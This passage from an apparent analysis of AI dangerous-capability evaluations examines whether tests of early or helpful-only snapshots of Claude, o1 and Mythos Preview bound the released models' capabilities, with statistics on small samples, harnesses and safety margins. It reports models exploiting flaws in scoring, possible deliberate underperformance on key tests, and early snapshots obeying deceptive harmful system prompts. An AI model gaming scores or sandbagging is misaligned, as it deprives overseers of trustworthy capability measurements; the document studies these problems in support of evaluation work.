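| Expert virology trial, Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | Not tested |
| Virology task 1, Opus 4 | Lower than final, no score given | 0.83 |
| Virology task 1, Sonnet 4 | Lower than final, no score given | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2, Opus 4 | 0.720, highest of all versions | No separate score |
| Virology task 2, Sonnet 4 | 0.635, highest of all versions | No separate score |
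| Virology questions with images, Opus 4.5 | 0.477, highest of all versions | No separate score |
| **Autonomy** | | |
| Training a four-legged robot, Sonnet 4 | About 1 | 0.35 |
| Hard software repairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No score given | 23% |
| **Hacking** | | |
| Custom challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No separate score | 13 of 23 easy, 4 of 13 medium |
| CyBench, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No score given | 22 of 39 each |

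The robot task is the only row with a number for both the snapshot and the final model. The model has to write and tune a program that trains a four-legged robot to perform well at a control task, and a score of 1 marks the threshold. Sonnet 4's best score was 0.35, while an earlier snapshot reached the threshold. At face value, these scores show the snapshot overstating the final model's capability by a wide margin.

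Luck is a likely explanation because these are the best scores from several runs. Opus 4 scored 1.25 in one run but generally stayed well below the threshold, so an occasional run can turn out far better than the rest. If two equally capable versions each reached the threshold in 5% of runs and each got ten runs, only one of them would reach it nearly half the time. Anthropic also reports Sonnet 4's result inconsistently. The summary of the model's autonomy tests gives a score of about 1, apparently from the snapshot, while the detailed results give 0.35 for the final model.

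On the first virology task, the final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both outscored their helpful-only versions, perhaps because the helpful-only versions had missed some useful training. Here too, testing only the helpful-only versions would have understated the capabilities of both released models, though it is unclear by how much.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking ability with and without refusals but published one set of results. It found no sign that refusals had lowered the Claude 4 models' hacking scores. This makes the final models' scores easier to interpret but doesn't show whether hacking ability rose or fell during training.

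With Opus 4.5, Anthropic changed its public reporting of automated tests related to biological weapons, printing the highest score of any version instead of the final model's. This made the published figures more cautious and closer to what the decision-makers had seen. But it also removed the final model's score, which readers would need to measure the snapshot-to-release gap. Picking the highest score also raises the result a little by chance, so comparing it with an older model's single score would exaggerate progress. Printing both figures would solve these problems with little extra work.

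Anthropic continued to test several versions of its models in 2026, as it did with Opus 4.6. Its test of a helpful-only version of Opus 5 on influence campaigns separated refusals from skill but did not compare earlier and later snapshots. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Mythos Preview snapshots provide a more direct comparison.

### Changes in refusals and in skill

Anthropic found that early snapshots of Opus 4 almost always complied with system prompts that asked for deceptive and harmful behaviour, such as promoting sham medical products through an advice app. The final model complied far less often. The difference arose partly because Anthropic had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It later restored the dataset and made several other changes. Testing the early snapshots with such prompts would therefore have overstated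 what ordinary users could get from the released model.

Helpful-only versions can change in this way too. One test used for Opus 4.5 asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the safety screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic found that the two latest helpful-only versions often refused, while earlier ones refused less than 10% of the time on every task in the test. The earlier versions did about as well as the latest two on other biology tests, so they were probably a better guide to skill on this one. Testing several versions helps because a developer with only the latest helpful-only model might have mistaken its refusals for a lack of skill.

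Anthropic also looked for tests on which Opus 4.5's scores had fallen substantially during training. It resampled the results 30 times and flagged a test if an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the average score has to fall by slightly more than one standard deviation before the check flags the test.

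No later snapshot did substantially worse than an earlier one on the tests Anthropic compared, except in two groups of tests. In one, later snapshots refused more often. The other consisted of two AI research tests that gave models an incentive to exploit flaws in the scoring.

This is the best evidence in Anthropic's 2025 cards about whether earlier snapshots understate or overstate a released model's capabilities. It suggests that Opus 4.5 rarely lost much skill during training, and that an earlier snapshot was unlikely to overstate the final model's capability by much after accounting for refusals. It also makes chance a more likely explanation for the reported finding that different snapshots were strongest in different domains, because any lead an earlier snapshot had must have been fairly small or due to refusals.

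However, the check is one-sided because Anthropic doesn't report how many tests showed a rise of the same size. That number, which could be calculated from the same data, would show how often the earlier snapshots understated the later ones' capabilities.

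## What have outside evaluators found, and how much of it could be chance?

The best outside comparison of two snapshots comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported 6 of 10 for a newer snapshot. Two equally able versions would often differ by that much by chance. But the newer snapshot also completed a second simulation that the earlier one never had, and together the two results make a real improvement likely. In most other published cases, outside evaluators tested only an early version, so their reports can't show how the released model differed.

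### Two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI calls the simulation "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a small corporate network and has to work through 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and triggering alarms carries no penalty, so completing the simulation doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

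AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April) reported that the earlier snapshot was the first model to finish the simulation. That snapshot never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulation, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) reported that the newer snapshot completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

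| Test | First snapshot | Newer snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, attempts completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 22 of 32 | Shown only on a chart |
| Cooling Tower, attempts completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Expert-level hacking challenges | 73% | No separate score |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the source of the 0 of 10 for Cooling Tower, identifies the newer snapshot as the version Anthropic gave to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Anthropic gave the partners their version on 7 April. If Epoch is right, AISI first tested an internal snapshot and then the model outsiders were using, and the earlier snapshot understated the released model. AISI's April post didn't distinguish the version it had tested from the one Anthropic had announced, so readers could easily have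 taken 3 of 10 as the released model's score.

The conditions seem to have been the same. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt both times. It mentions no change to the tools or simulations, and in May it still listed improving its existing simulations as future work.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides a rough check on whether AISI made its simulation, The Last Ones, much easier. According to AISI figures collected in R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.5 completed the simulation in 2 of 10 attempts at first and 3 of 10 in May. It would probably have improved more if the simulation had become much easier. The check is weak, though, because each result also comes from only ten attempts. The model may have changed too, since the news site The Decoder calls it GPT-5.5-Cyber in its caption to AISI's May chart.

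AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks can't settle whether one snapshot is more capable than another. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a better snapshot could not have scored higher on them.

### What ten attempts can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson method, which is fairly accurate for small counts, gives an interval of about 11–60% for 3 successes out of 10 and 31–83% for 6 out of 10. These intervals overlap, so both snapshots could have had the same true success rate, such as 45%.

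The first snapshot succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six of ten. If the two were equally able, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%. The newer snapshot would have needed nine successes to meet that threshold, given the first one's three.

The snapshots may still have differed in ability. Even if their true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time. Someone who began with no view about either success rate (uniform priors) should, after seeing these results, put the chance that the newer snapshot is better at about 90%.

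The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case. On their own, a rise from 0 to 3 in ten attempts gives a p-value of 0.21. An exact test that compares the snapshots within each simulation and then combines the results gives about 0.07. That just misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and the test assumes that only the snapshot changed. AISI may also have been more likely to publish a gain than no gain, the same possible bias as in OpenAI's figures for o1-preview.

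Epoch AI's wider comparison also put the Glasswing version ahead of the earlier Mythos snapshot. Its index of about 15 hacking benchmarks put the Glasswing version about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Epoch AI judged the earlier snapshot very close to GPT-5.5. But AISI's simulations contribute to the Glasswing version's lead, so the index is not independent evidence. The two versions also took partly different tests. For example, Epoch AI used the early snapshot's score on CTI-REALM, a test of cyber defence, and the Glasswing version's score on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known flaws in a browser engine.

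AISI concluded that later versions of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities". The evidence supports this conclusion but not the stronger claim that further training doubled the model's success rate, because the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to far more than 30 points.

### How many attempts would be enough?

The number of independent attempts that each version needs is roughly:

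n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% takes about 40 attempts per version, and detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 385 attempts could use 38.5 billion tokens for each version.

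Giving both versions the same set of tasks reduces this number, because some tasks are hard for any version and some are easy. If each version gets its own tasks, one may look better because it drew easier ones. With shared tasks, that luck affects both versions and largely cancels out. For one attempt per task by each version, the number of tasks needed is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

D is the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails, and d is the difference between their success rates. If the results were unrelated, versions with success rates of 50% and 60% would differ on half the tasks, which again gives a requirement of 385 tasks. Two snapshots of one model should match far more often. If the newer one gained 15% of the tasks and lost 5%, D would be 0.20 and about 150 tasks would be enough.

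US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British AI safety institutes, jointly tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 on the 40 hacking exercises in CyBench, with ten attempts at each, and published the results for each exercise. Averaged over all attempts, o1 succeeded 34.5% of the time and the older o1-preview 25.8%, with standard errors of 7.1 and 6.5 points. If the two models had faced separate sets of exercises, the 8.7-point difference would have had a standard error of 9.6 points and could easily have been chance. But they mostly succeeded and failed on the same exercises, so comparing them exercise by exercise cuts the standard error to about 4 points.

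On these figures, an evaluator trying to detect a 10-point difference would need about 280 exercises per version if each version were tested on a separate set, but only about 45 if both were tested on the same set. The figures come from two different models, and two snapshots of one model would probably agree even more. The result is also less secure than the standard error suggests, because three exercises account for most of o1's lead.

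More attempts at the same tasks help much less. o1 solved 13 of the 40 exercises in all ten attempts and 22 in none, so repetition added much information on only five. The institutes ran 400 attempts with o1, but its average score was only about as precise as one from 45 independent attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar pattern. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

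So even 385 attempts at The Last Ones would measure success on one simulated network very precisely but provide little evidence about others. The problem is worse because the steps must be completed in order. If most of the first snapshot's failed attempts stopped at the same obstacle, learning to get past it could have produced the whole rise from 3 to 6. An evaluator also can't treat ten attempts at 32 steps as 320 separate results, because a model that gets stuck at step 10 never tries the later ones. The success on Cooling Tower is valuable mainly because it comes from a different network.

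### What else can look like an effect of training?

A change of tools can be mistaken for an effect of training, as with OpenAI's two scores for o3-mini. Outside evaluators face the same problem with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.

METR's test of an early o1 snapshot in 2024 is the best-documented example. With a simple harness, the snapshot seemed to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the harness, partly by adding a choice among six options at each step. The same snapshot then did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, had done with the simple harness, and about as well as people given two hours per task. If METR had used the simple harness on this snapshot and the adapted one on a later snapshot, it would have recorded a large gain even if OpenAI had done no training in between.

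METR estimated that about 70% of the failures remaining after these changes were probably spurious. OpenAI lists several reasons METR gave for not treating the result as an upper limit, including that METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had trained the model to use. If a hypothetical agent succeeded on 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures were spurious, its success rate without the faults that caused them could be anywhere from 40% to 82%. The top of that range is unlikely, because an agent that gets past a formatting error can still fail at the task.

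The American and British institutes had the same problem with their early version of o1. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, tested these changes on separate practice tasks, and then reran the full tests. With the changes, o1 solved 45% of the CyBench exercises at least once in ten attempts, and o1-preview solved 35%. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, a near-final o1 had scored lower than o1-preview.

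This reversal fits OpenAI's explanation that o1 lost points by following instructions poorly. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the exercises were different, the snapshots may have been different too, and the institutes had adapted their harness to o1. Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who gave the same explanation but no scores to support it.

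Revised tasks can change a score in the same way. METR (2026) updated its estimates for many models after adding tasks and switching to new test software, although the models had not changed. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. AISI's April post gives Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level hacking challenges, but R&D World lists 68.6% from AISI's comparison with GPT-5.5, probably for the same snapshot. A slightly different set of tasks or a fresh run could cause a 4-point drop between two snapshots that looks like damage from late training.

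The number of attempts matters most for claims that a model did something for the first time. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 97% chance in ten. In AISI's April chart, several older models had only five attempts at the full token limit, so they had fewer chances to finish The Last Ones than Mythos Preview did. Chance could also explain the first snapshot's failure on Cooling Tower, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time.

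A model can also raise its score by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. OpenAI saw o1-preview do this on hacking tasks but did not see o1 do it. If an evaluator misses the cheating, training that makes a model cheat more or less will look like a gain or loss of skill. METR therefore searches its test records for signs of cheating, automatically and by hand, and several people check suspicious runs before METR settles the scores.

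The gap between two models' scores can depend on how strictly evaluators score unexpected solutions, even when there is no cheating. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws, Mythos Preview produced 157 working attacks through the intended flaw and GPT-5.5 produced 120, a lead of 31%. In R&D World's table, the totals for attacks by any route are 226 and 210, a lead of 8%. The gap between two snapshots could also depend on the scoring if one were better at finding shortcuts.

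### METR's test of an early Mythos Preview

METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which the model should succeed half the time. The Decoder reported a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR called measurements in this range "unstable".

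An interval this wide could hide a large difference between versions. If the released model's true horizon were 30 hours and the snapshot's 15, both would lie well inside it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an even wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. The early snapshot's result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do long software tasks, but a poor baseline for measuring what later training added.

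The ratio between two time horizons can also be a poor measure of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. A snapshot whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

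METR's list of results in August 2026 had an entry for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" but none for the version that Glasswing partners received. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, covers public models. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make it easier to tell very capable versions apart, but to measure the gap between the early snapshot and the later version, METR would have to run the tasks on both.

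### Did evaluators test the released models again?

Outside evaluators have tested early versions of models since at least GPT-4. In 2023, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, examined whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. It found them ineffective at this, though it could not train them further for the purpose. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 Technical Report that the team had not had the final version, which had improvements relevant to the earlier versions' limitations, such as handling longer texts and, in some cases, better problem-solving. OpenAI did not say how much these improvements affected performance on the team's tasks.

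The table covers the main outside tests of early versions.

| Evaluator and model | Year of first test | Later test of the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 | 2023 | None reported at launch |
| US AISI and UK AISI, o1 | 2024 | None in their joint report |
| METR, o1 | 2024 | Yes, but with a different measure |
| METR, Mythos Preview | 2026 | None listed by August 2026 |
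| AISI, Mythos Preview | 2026 | Yes, on the same two simulations |

According to Lee, METR later put o1's time horizon at about 40 minutes. Its 2024 test had instead compared o1's overall performance with that of people who had two hours per task, so the two results don't show whether o1 improved before release. The American and British institutes said their report "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1".

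Evaluators rarely repeat their tests, partly for lack of time. A time-horizon measurement usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its pre-release evaluation. By the time the released version is available, evaluators often have a newer model to test. They may also have lost access to the snapshot, in which case they can't rerun it with an improved harness or revised tasks. A developer could cheaply prevent this by keeping the snapshot available to evaluators for a few weeks after launch.

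## When is testing an earlier snapshot conservative?

Testing an earlier snapshot is conservative when the snapshot scores at least as high as the released model could when used by attackers. For this to hold, the snapshot must not refuse, and testers must get as much out of it as attackers will get out of the released model. Later training must also add no relevant ability, or less than the developer's safety margin allows for. This last condition is usually the hardest to establish. A high score on a snapshot is therefore good evidence of danger, but a low score rules danger out only if it is well below the threshold.

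### The conditions and how they fail

In the notation used earlier, a snapshot test sets an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the released model if:

c_s × e_s × (1 − r_s) + g ≥ c × e_a

The left side has the snapshot's underlying capability, the share of it that testers elicited and its refusal rate, plus a safety margin, g. The right side has the released model's capability and e_a, the share an attacker could draw out after getting past its refusals. Only the totals matter, so very good elicitation can make up for some later growth in capability. If testers draw out 90% of a capability of 0.50, the snapshot scores 45%. An attacker who could draw out 80% of a released model's capability of 0.55 would get only 44%.

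Refusals are the easiest of these problems to fix. A helpful-only version should bring r_s close to zero, although Anthropic's two latest helpful-only versions of Opus 4.5 still often refused one biology test. METR (2024) classes refusals as "spurious" failures in its elicitation guidelines, meaning ones that a bug fix or a little extra training would remove. It advises evaluators to fix the problem and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. Counting refusals as successes may overstate the model's ability, but that is the safer error when trying to rule out danger.

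Deliberate underperformance is harder to remove. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that helpful-only training corrects a bad habit only if the model shows it during training. A general aversion to harmful tasks will show up often and so be trained away, but a model that underperforms on just a few important tests may never be corrected. The post judged the models of its time barely capable of this, but that is weak evidence about current models.

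Whether elicitation is good enough depends on who the attackers are. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. But no team can match everyone who might work on an openly released model over several years. A test that was conservative at launch can stop being conservative as elicitation techniques improve. Redwood Research suggests rerunning the tests periodically, which helps only if the developer can still restrict access to the model. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't withdraw them, so the original safety margin has to cover all later improvements.

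Later training can make the released model more capable than the tested snapshot, even if the developer never targets a dangerous skill. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, probably improved at hacking before launch because it got better at following instructions. The snapshot's results are most reliable as an upper limit when the developer releases the tested weights unchanged. If the only remaining training teaches refusals, there is still a small risk that dangerous skills will improve, since one round of training can affect several behaviours.

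### Why a high score is stronger evidence than a low one

If a snapshot can do something dangerous, the released model probably can too. Safety training mostly seems to leave capability in place, and someone who steals the weights might restore a lost skill with a little extra training.

A high score can still be misleading, because it may result from luck, a flaw in the scoring, or answers that appeared in the training data. METR advises evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude a task with a high score. This is sensible because a developer under pressure to launch could otherwise explain away an inconvenient result. If the tested version had extra training in the dangerous skill, its score is also better evidence of what someone who stole the model could build than of what ordinary users could get.

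A low snapshot score has many more possible explanations than a high one, including refusals, poor tools, bad luck and skills the model has yet to learn, so it is weaker evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer thinks the released model is equally likely to be above or below the danger threshold. The snapshot has a 60% chance of scoring above the threshold if the released model will be above it, and a 5% chance if the released model will be below it. A snapshot score above the threshold then raises the probability that the released model will be above it from 50% to 92%, but a score below the threshold lowers that probability only to 30%.

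The Frontier Model Forum notes that missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests, so developers may prefer to test too many models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when the company released its Claude 4 models, required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The same safeguards can therefore follow whether a developer has found a danger or only failed to rule one out, although saying that a danger hasn't been ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying it has been found.

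### The rule-out calculation

A developer can rule out a danger on the basis of a snapshot if:

snapshot score + sampling error + weak elicitation + later growth < threshold

Each of the last three terms on the left is an allowance, in percentage points, for one way the score could be too low. In a hypothetical example, a helpful-only snapshot solves 38 of 100 tasks and the threshold is 50%. The developer is confident in its elicitation, so it sets the elicitation allowance to zero.

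At one-sided 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 1.645 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100), or about 8 points. This calculation treats the 100 tasks as a random sample of the tasks that matter. The developer allows another 10 points for later growth.

| | Snapshot | Release candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 38% | 38% |
| Sampling error | 8 | 8 |
| Weak elicitation | 0 | 0 |
| Later growth | 10 | 3 |
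| Total | 56% | 49% |
| Below the 50% threshold? | No | Yes, barely |

The snapshot's total of 56% means only that the developer can't yet rule out a score above 50% for the released model. It isn't a prediction of the released model's score.

Suppose the developer then repeats the test on the release candidate, which also solves 38 tasks. Little training remains, so the developer can justify cutting the growth allowance to 3 points, and the total falls to 49%. If the candidate had solved one more task, the total would have been slightly over 50% and the rule-out would have failed.

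The rule-out also depends on allowing zero points for better elicitation, which is optimistic. The 8 points that METR gained by giving GPT-4 better tools and prompts may have been due to chance, but an allowance of only 2 points would raise the release candidate's total to 51%.

A larger test of the snapshot would not have helped much. With 10 points set aside for growth, the developer would need about 1,600 tasks at the same success rate to get the sampling error below 2 points. Testing again later in training is probably cheaper.

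Adding the full allowances for sampling error and growth is cautious, because the two worst cases are unlikely to occur together. Suppose the developer's best guess for growth is 4 points, with a 95% upper limit of 10. If the errors in the score and the growth estimate are independent and roughly normal, their combined allowance is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points, and the total for the snapshot is 38 + 4 + 10 = 52%. This is 4 points lower than the simple sum but still too high. The simple sum is the better default, since developers rarely know enough about growth to justify the finer calculation.

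METR (2024) recommends much the same procedure in an example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities. Evaluators measure a score, adjust it for further training and elicitation, and compare the result with a threshold set in advance. If the 95% confidence interval still includes the threshold, they either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above it. METR requires a correction when evaluators stop as soon as they get a passing result, because each rerun makes it more likely that they get one by chance.

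The size of the adjustment depends on the decision. METR distinguishes between storing a model's weights, using the model internally, deploying it and building a stronger version. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to allow for any further training outsiders might do, so a score low enough for a limited launch may not be low enough for an open release.

### How to set the growth allowance

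In the example, the 10 points for growth are an assumption. A developer can base the figure on evidence in several ways.

| Basis for the allowance | Cost | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Trend across snapshots | Several rounds of automated tests | Sudden jumps, new kinds of training |
| Gains in earlier models | Low, if old snapshots and scores survive | Changed training methods, few past cases |
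| Extra training towards the dangerous task | Data, specialist staff, computing power and security | Weaker than the developer's own later training |
| Repeat tests of the final model | Days to weeks before launch | Tests too slow to repeat |

A trend is easy to measure but imprecise. Suppose three evenly spaced snapshots score 30%, 34% and 38% on separate sets of 100 tasks, and the remaining training is as long as one of the gaps between them. A straight line predicts a final score of 42%, but each score has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the prediction's one-sided 95% upper limit is about 54%. Using the same tasks for every snapshot would make the trend more precise, but the prediction could still be wrong if the trend changed. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved abruptly when the company allowed it longer answers.

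Trends are easier to extrapolate on a scale that rises smoothly. METR's 2024 protocol groups tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level before. It averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get L, and converts the total into hours:

H = 4^L / 60

METR gives the example of a model that scores 1.7 hours. If later training raised its success rate by 10 points on each of the three levels that cover tasks of 1 to 64 hours, L would rise by 0.3 and the score would rise to about 2.6 hours. An allowance for growth on this scale therefore multiplies the score, here by about 1.5. METR had not confirmed by experiment that scores on this scale rise smoothly with computing power. It offered only one rule-out, which applied to models that score under an hour and allowed for a further scale-up of up to four times. This is little help with current frontier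 models, which can complete much longer tasks.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests watching easily measured "leading indicators" during training, such as benchmark scores and how well the model predicts scientific text. It also mentions giving partial credit on hard tasks, which can reveal progress before a model completes any of them. But it says that predicting final capabilities from early snapshots is challenging. These indicators are more useful for deciding when to run a full test than for choosing how much to add to an early snapshot's score.

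Gains in earlier models are a better guide to how large unexpected gains can be. A 10-point allowance would have covered three of the five gains that OpenAI reported for the launched o1-preview, but not the 13-point rise in software repair or the 16-point rise in hacking. METR found that OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 improved its performance on agentic tasks about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. A developer that tested before most post-training would therefore need a far larger allowance than one that tested near the end.

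Past gains can overstate or understate later ones. METR warns that its GPT-4 figures may be too low for dangerous tasks, because OpenAI had probably done less to improve performance on them and more easy gains may have remained. A developer that scales up reinforcement learning or introduces a new kind of practice can't assume that the old gains still apply. Gains in percentage points also depend on the starting score. A gain may barely show on a test that the earlier model almost always passed or almost always failed.

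To bring out in advance what later training might add, a developer can train the snapshot further on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This is the most direct way to find skills the snapshot almost has, and it also reduces doubts about elicitation. In July 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested helpful-only models but had not reported training them for specific dangerous tasks.

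Redwood Research describes several ways this method can fail. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model may still underperform on one of the other five. If the training tasks are too similar to the test tasks, the developer may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing an existing one. Training on human examples can also limit a model's performance, because its best strategy may be one that people wouldn't use. For instance, AI agents on a test of machine-learning research checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

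The method can also fall short because the developer spends much less on it than on the rest of training. A week of extra training on hacking may not reproduce the capabilities that months of reinforcement learning on software will add. If the method does work, it produces a more dangerous model that the developer then has to keep secure.

Repeating the tests on the final model measures its capabilities directly instead of predicting them from an earlier snapshot. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish mostly automated comparisons within days, so a developer short of time can run the full set of tests on an earlier snapshot and repeat only the automated ones on the final model.

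Even a repeat test must be fairly large to justify a small allowance. Suppose the snapshot and the final model get different results on 10% of the tasks, and each solves half of those. Their scores are equal, but with 100 tasks the one-sided 95% upper limit for the true gain is about 5 points. Lowering that limit to 3 points would take about 300 tasks. If the final model has taken the complete test, the developer can skip this comparison and use the new score in the rule-out calculation.

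The four methods work best together. Past gains give a starting figure, a trend can show that this figure is too low, and extra training can reveal skills that neither would predict. The developer should use a repeat test to settle any case close to the threshold, and without one should treat the danger as not ruled out.

A developer can also limit capability growth instead of forecasting it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict further training of a model just below a threshold until stronger safeguards were in place. Another option is to test for an easier skill that the model should acquire before the dangerous one. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people 2 to 8 hours, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out both danger levels for AI research. The gap between the easier skill and the dangerous one provides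 part of the margin.

### How much margin does published guidance require?

METR, the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic's 2025 policy all call for some margin for later improvement, but none specifies its size. Anthropic committed to testing models without safety training, and to leaving headroom in case someone modified or stole a model in the months after testing. It also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. It acknowledged that estimating these effects was "very difficult given the state of research today".

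Anthropic's rule required repeating the full tests only when automated scores had improved by at least as much as expected from a fourfold increase in training computation, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Several weeks of late reinforcement learning could easily have stayed below both thresholds, so the rule didn't guarantee a full test of the released weights.

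Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this procedure with Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months and in which it argues for each risk judgement. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how the model changes the analysis. This gives the company more freedom to weigh different kinds of evidence, but it makes the size of any growth allowance harder to check unless Anthropic states it.

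Government guidance focuses on planning and elicitation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, covers both. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation to match the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, which is close to the second condition for a conservative test. In the United States, draft voluntary guidelines from the AI Safety Institute advised developers to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before developing it, according to FAS, a science policy group. A developer can compare its snapshots' scores with this estimate, and a snapshot already ahead of it would justify a larger growth allowance.

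METR's most useful advice is to check the margin afterwards. It asks evaluators to declare that their margin is large enough and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the projection. If developers published these comparisons, they would soon have far better evidence for setting the growth allowance than a handful of o1-preview scores.

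### Applying the conditions to different tests

Knowledge questions come closest to meeting the conditions. Models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions, and elicitation mostly requires clear prompts and reliable grading. The last stage of reinforcement learning changed the open models' scores on MMLU by only about a point, although DeepSeek-R1 gained 5 points on short factual questions. So for a snapshot taken after instruction training, an allowance of about 5 points seems reasonable, unless the developer plans to add specialist data. But this allowance only bounds the released model's score, and a model can help with a weapon in ways that multiple-choice questions don't test. Many models also already match experts on these questions, so the scores can't rule out expert-level knowledge.

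A fixed allowance is most likely to be too small for long agentic tasks. If a snapshot completes a 20-step task 38% of the time and every step is equally hard, later training that halved its error rate at each step would raise the completion rate to about 62%, a gain of 24 points. Estimating the improvement at each step and then calculating its effect on the whole task is better than using a fixed allowance. Repeated attempts on the snapshot can help forecast gains in reliability, but a developer whose result is anywhere near the threshold should rerun these tests on the final model.

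A developer usually can't repeat a human trial. The Frontier Model Forum considers these trials so expensive that developers might run them periodically to assess general risk rather than for each release. The margin then has to cover a new model as well as later training of the tested one. Automated tests can provide some evidence that two versions are similar, as Anthropic tried to show for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they are a weak guide to how much each version helps people.

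The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of snapshot. If participants have less skill, time or motivation than real attackers, the trial understates the danger whichever version they use. But organisers also remove some obstacles that attackers would face, such as working out a goal or getting access to a laboratory, which makes the trial more conservative. These effects are too uncertain to assume they cancel out. A trial on a snapshot can help rule out a dangerous capability when the result is far below the threshold, as Sonnet 4's was, but not when it is within a few points.

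Persuasion tests are the hardest to use for ruling out a dangerous capability. A model may refuse to write political messages, so the test needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Campaigners can also generate many messages and keep the ones that work, so a test that scores one message per topic probably understates what they could achieve. Late training often rewards answers that people prefer, which could plausibly make a model more persuasive. But the published scores are too inconsistent to establish how much growth to allow for between the snapshot and release.

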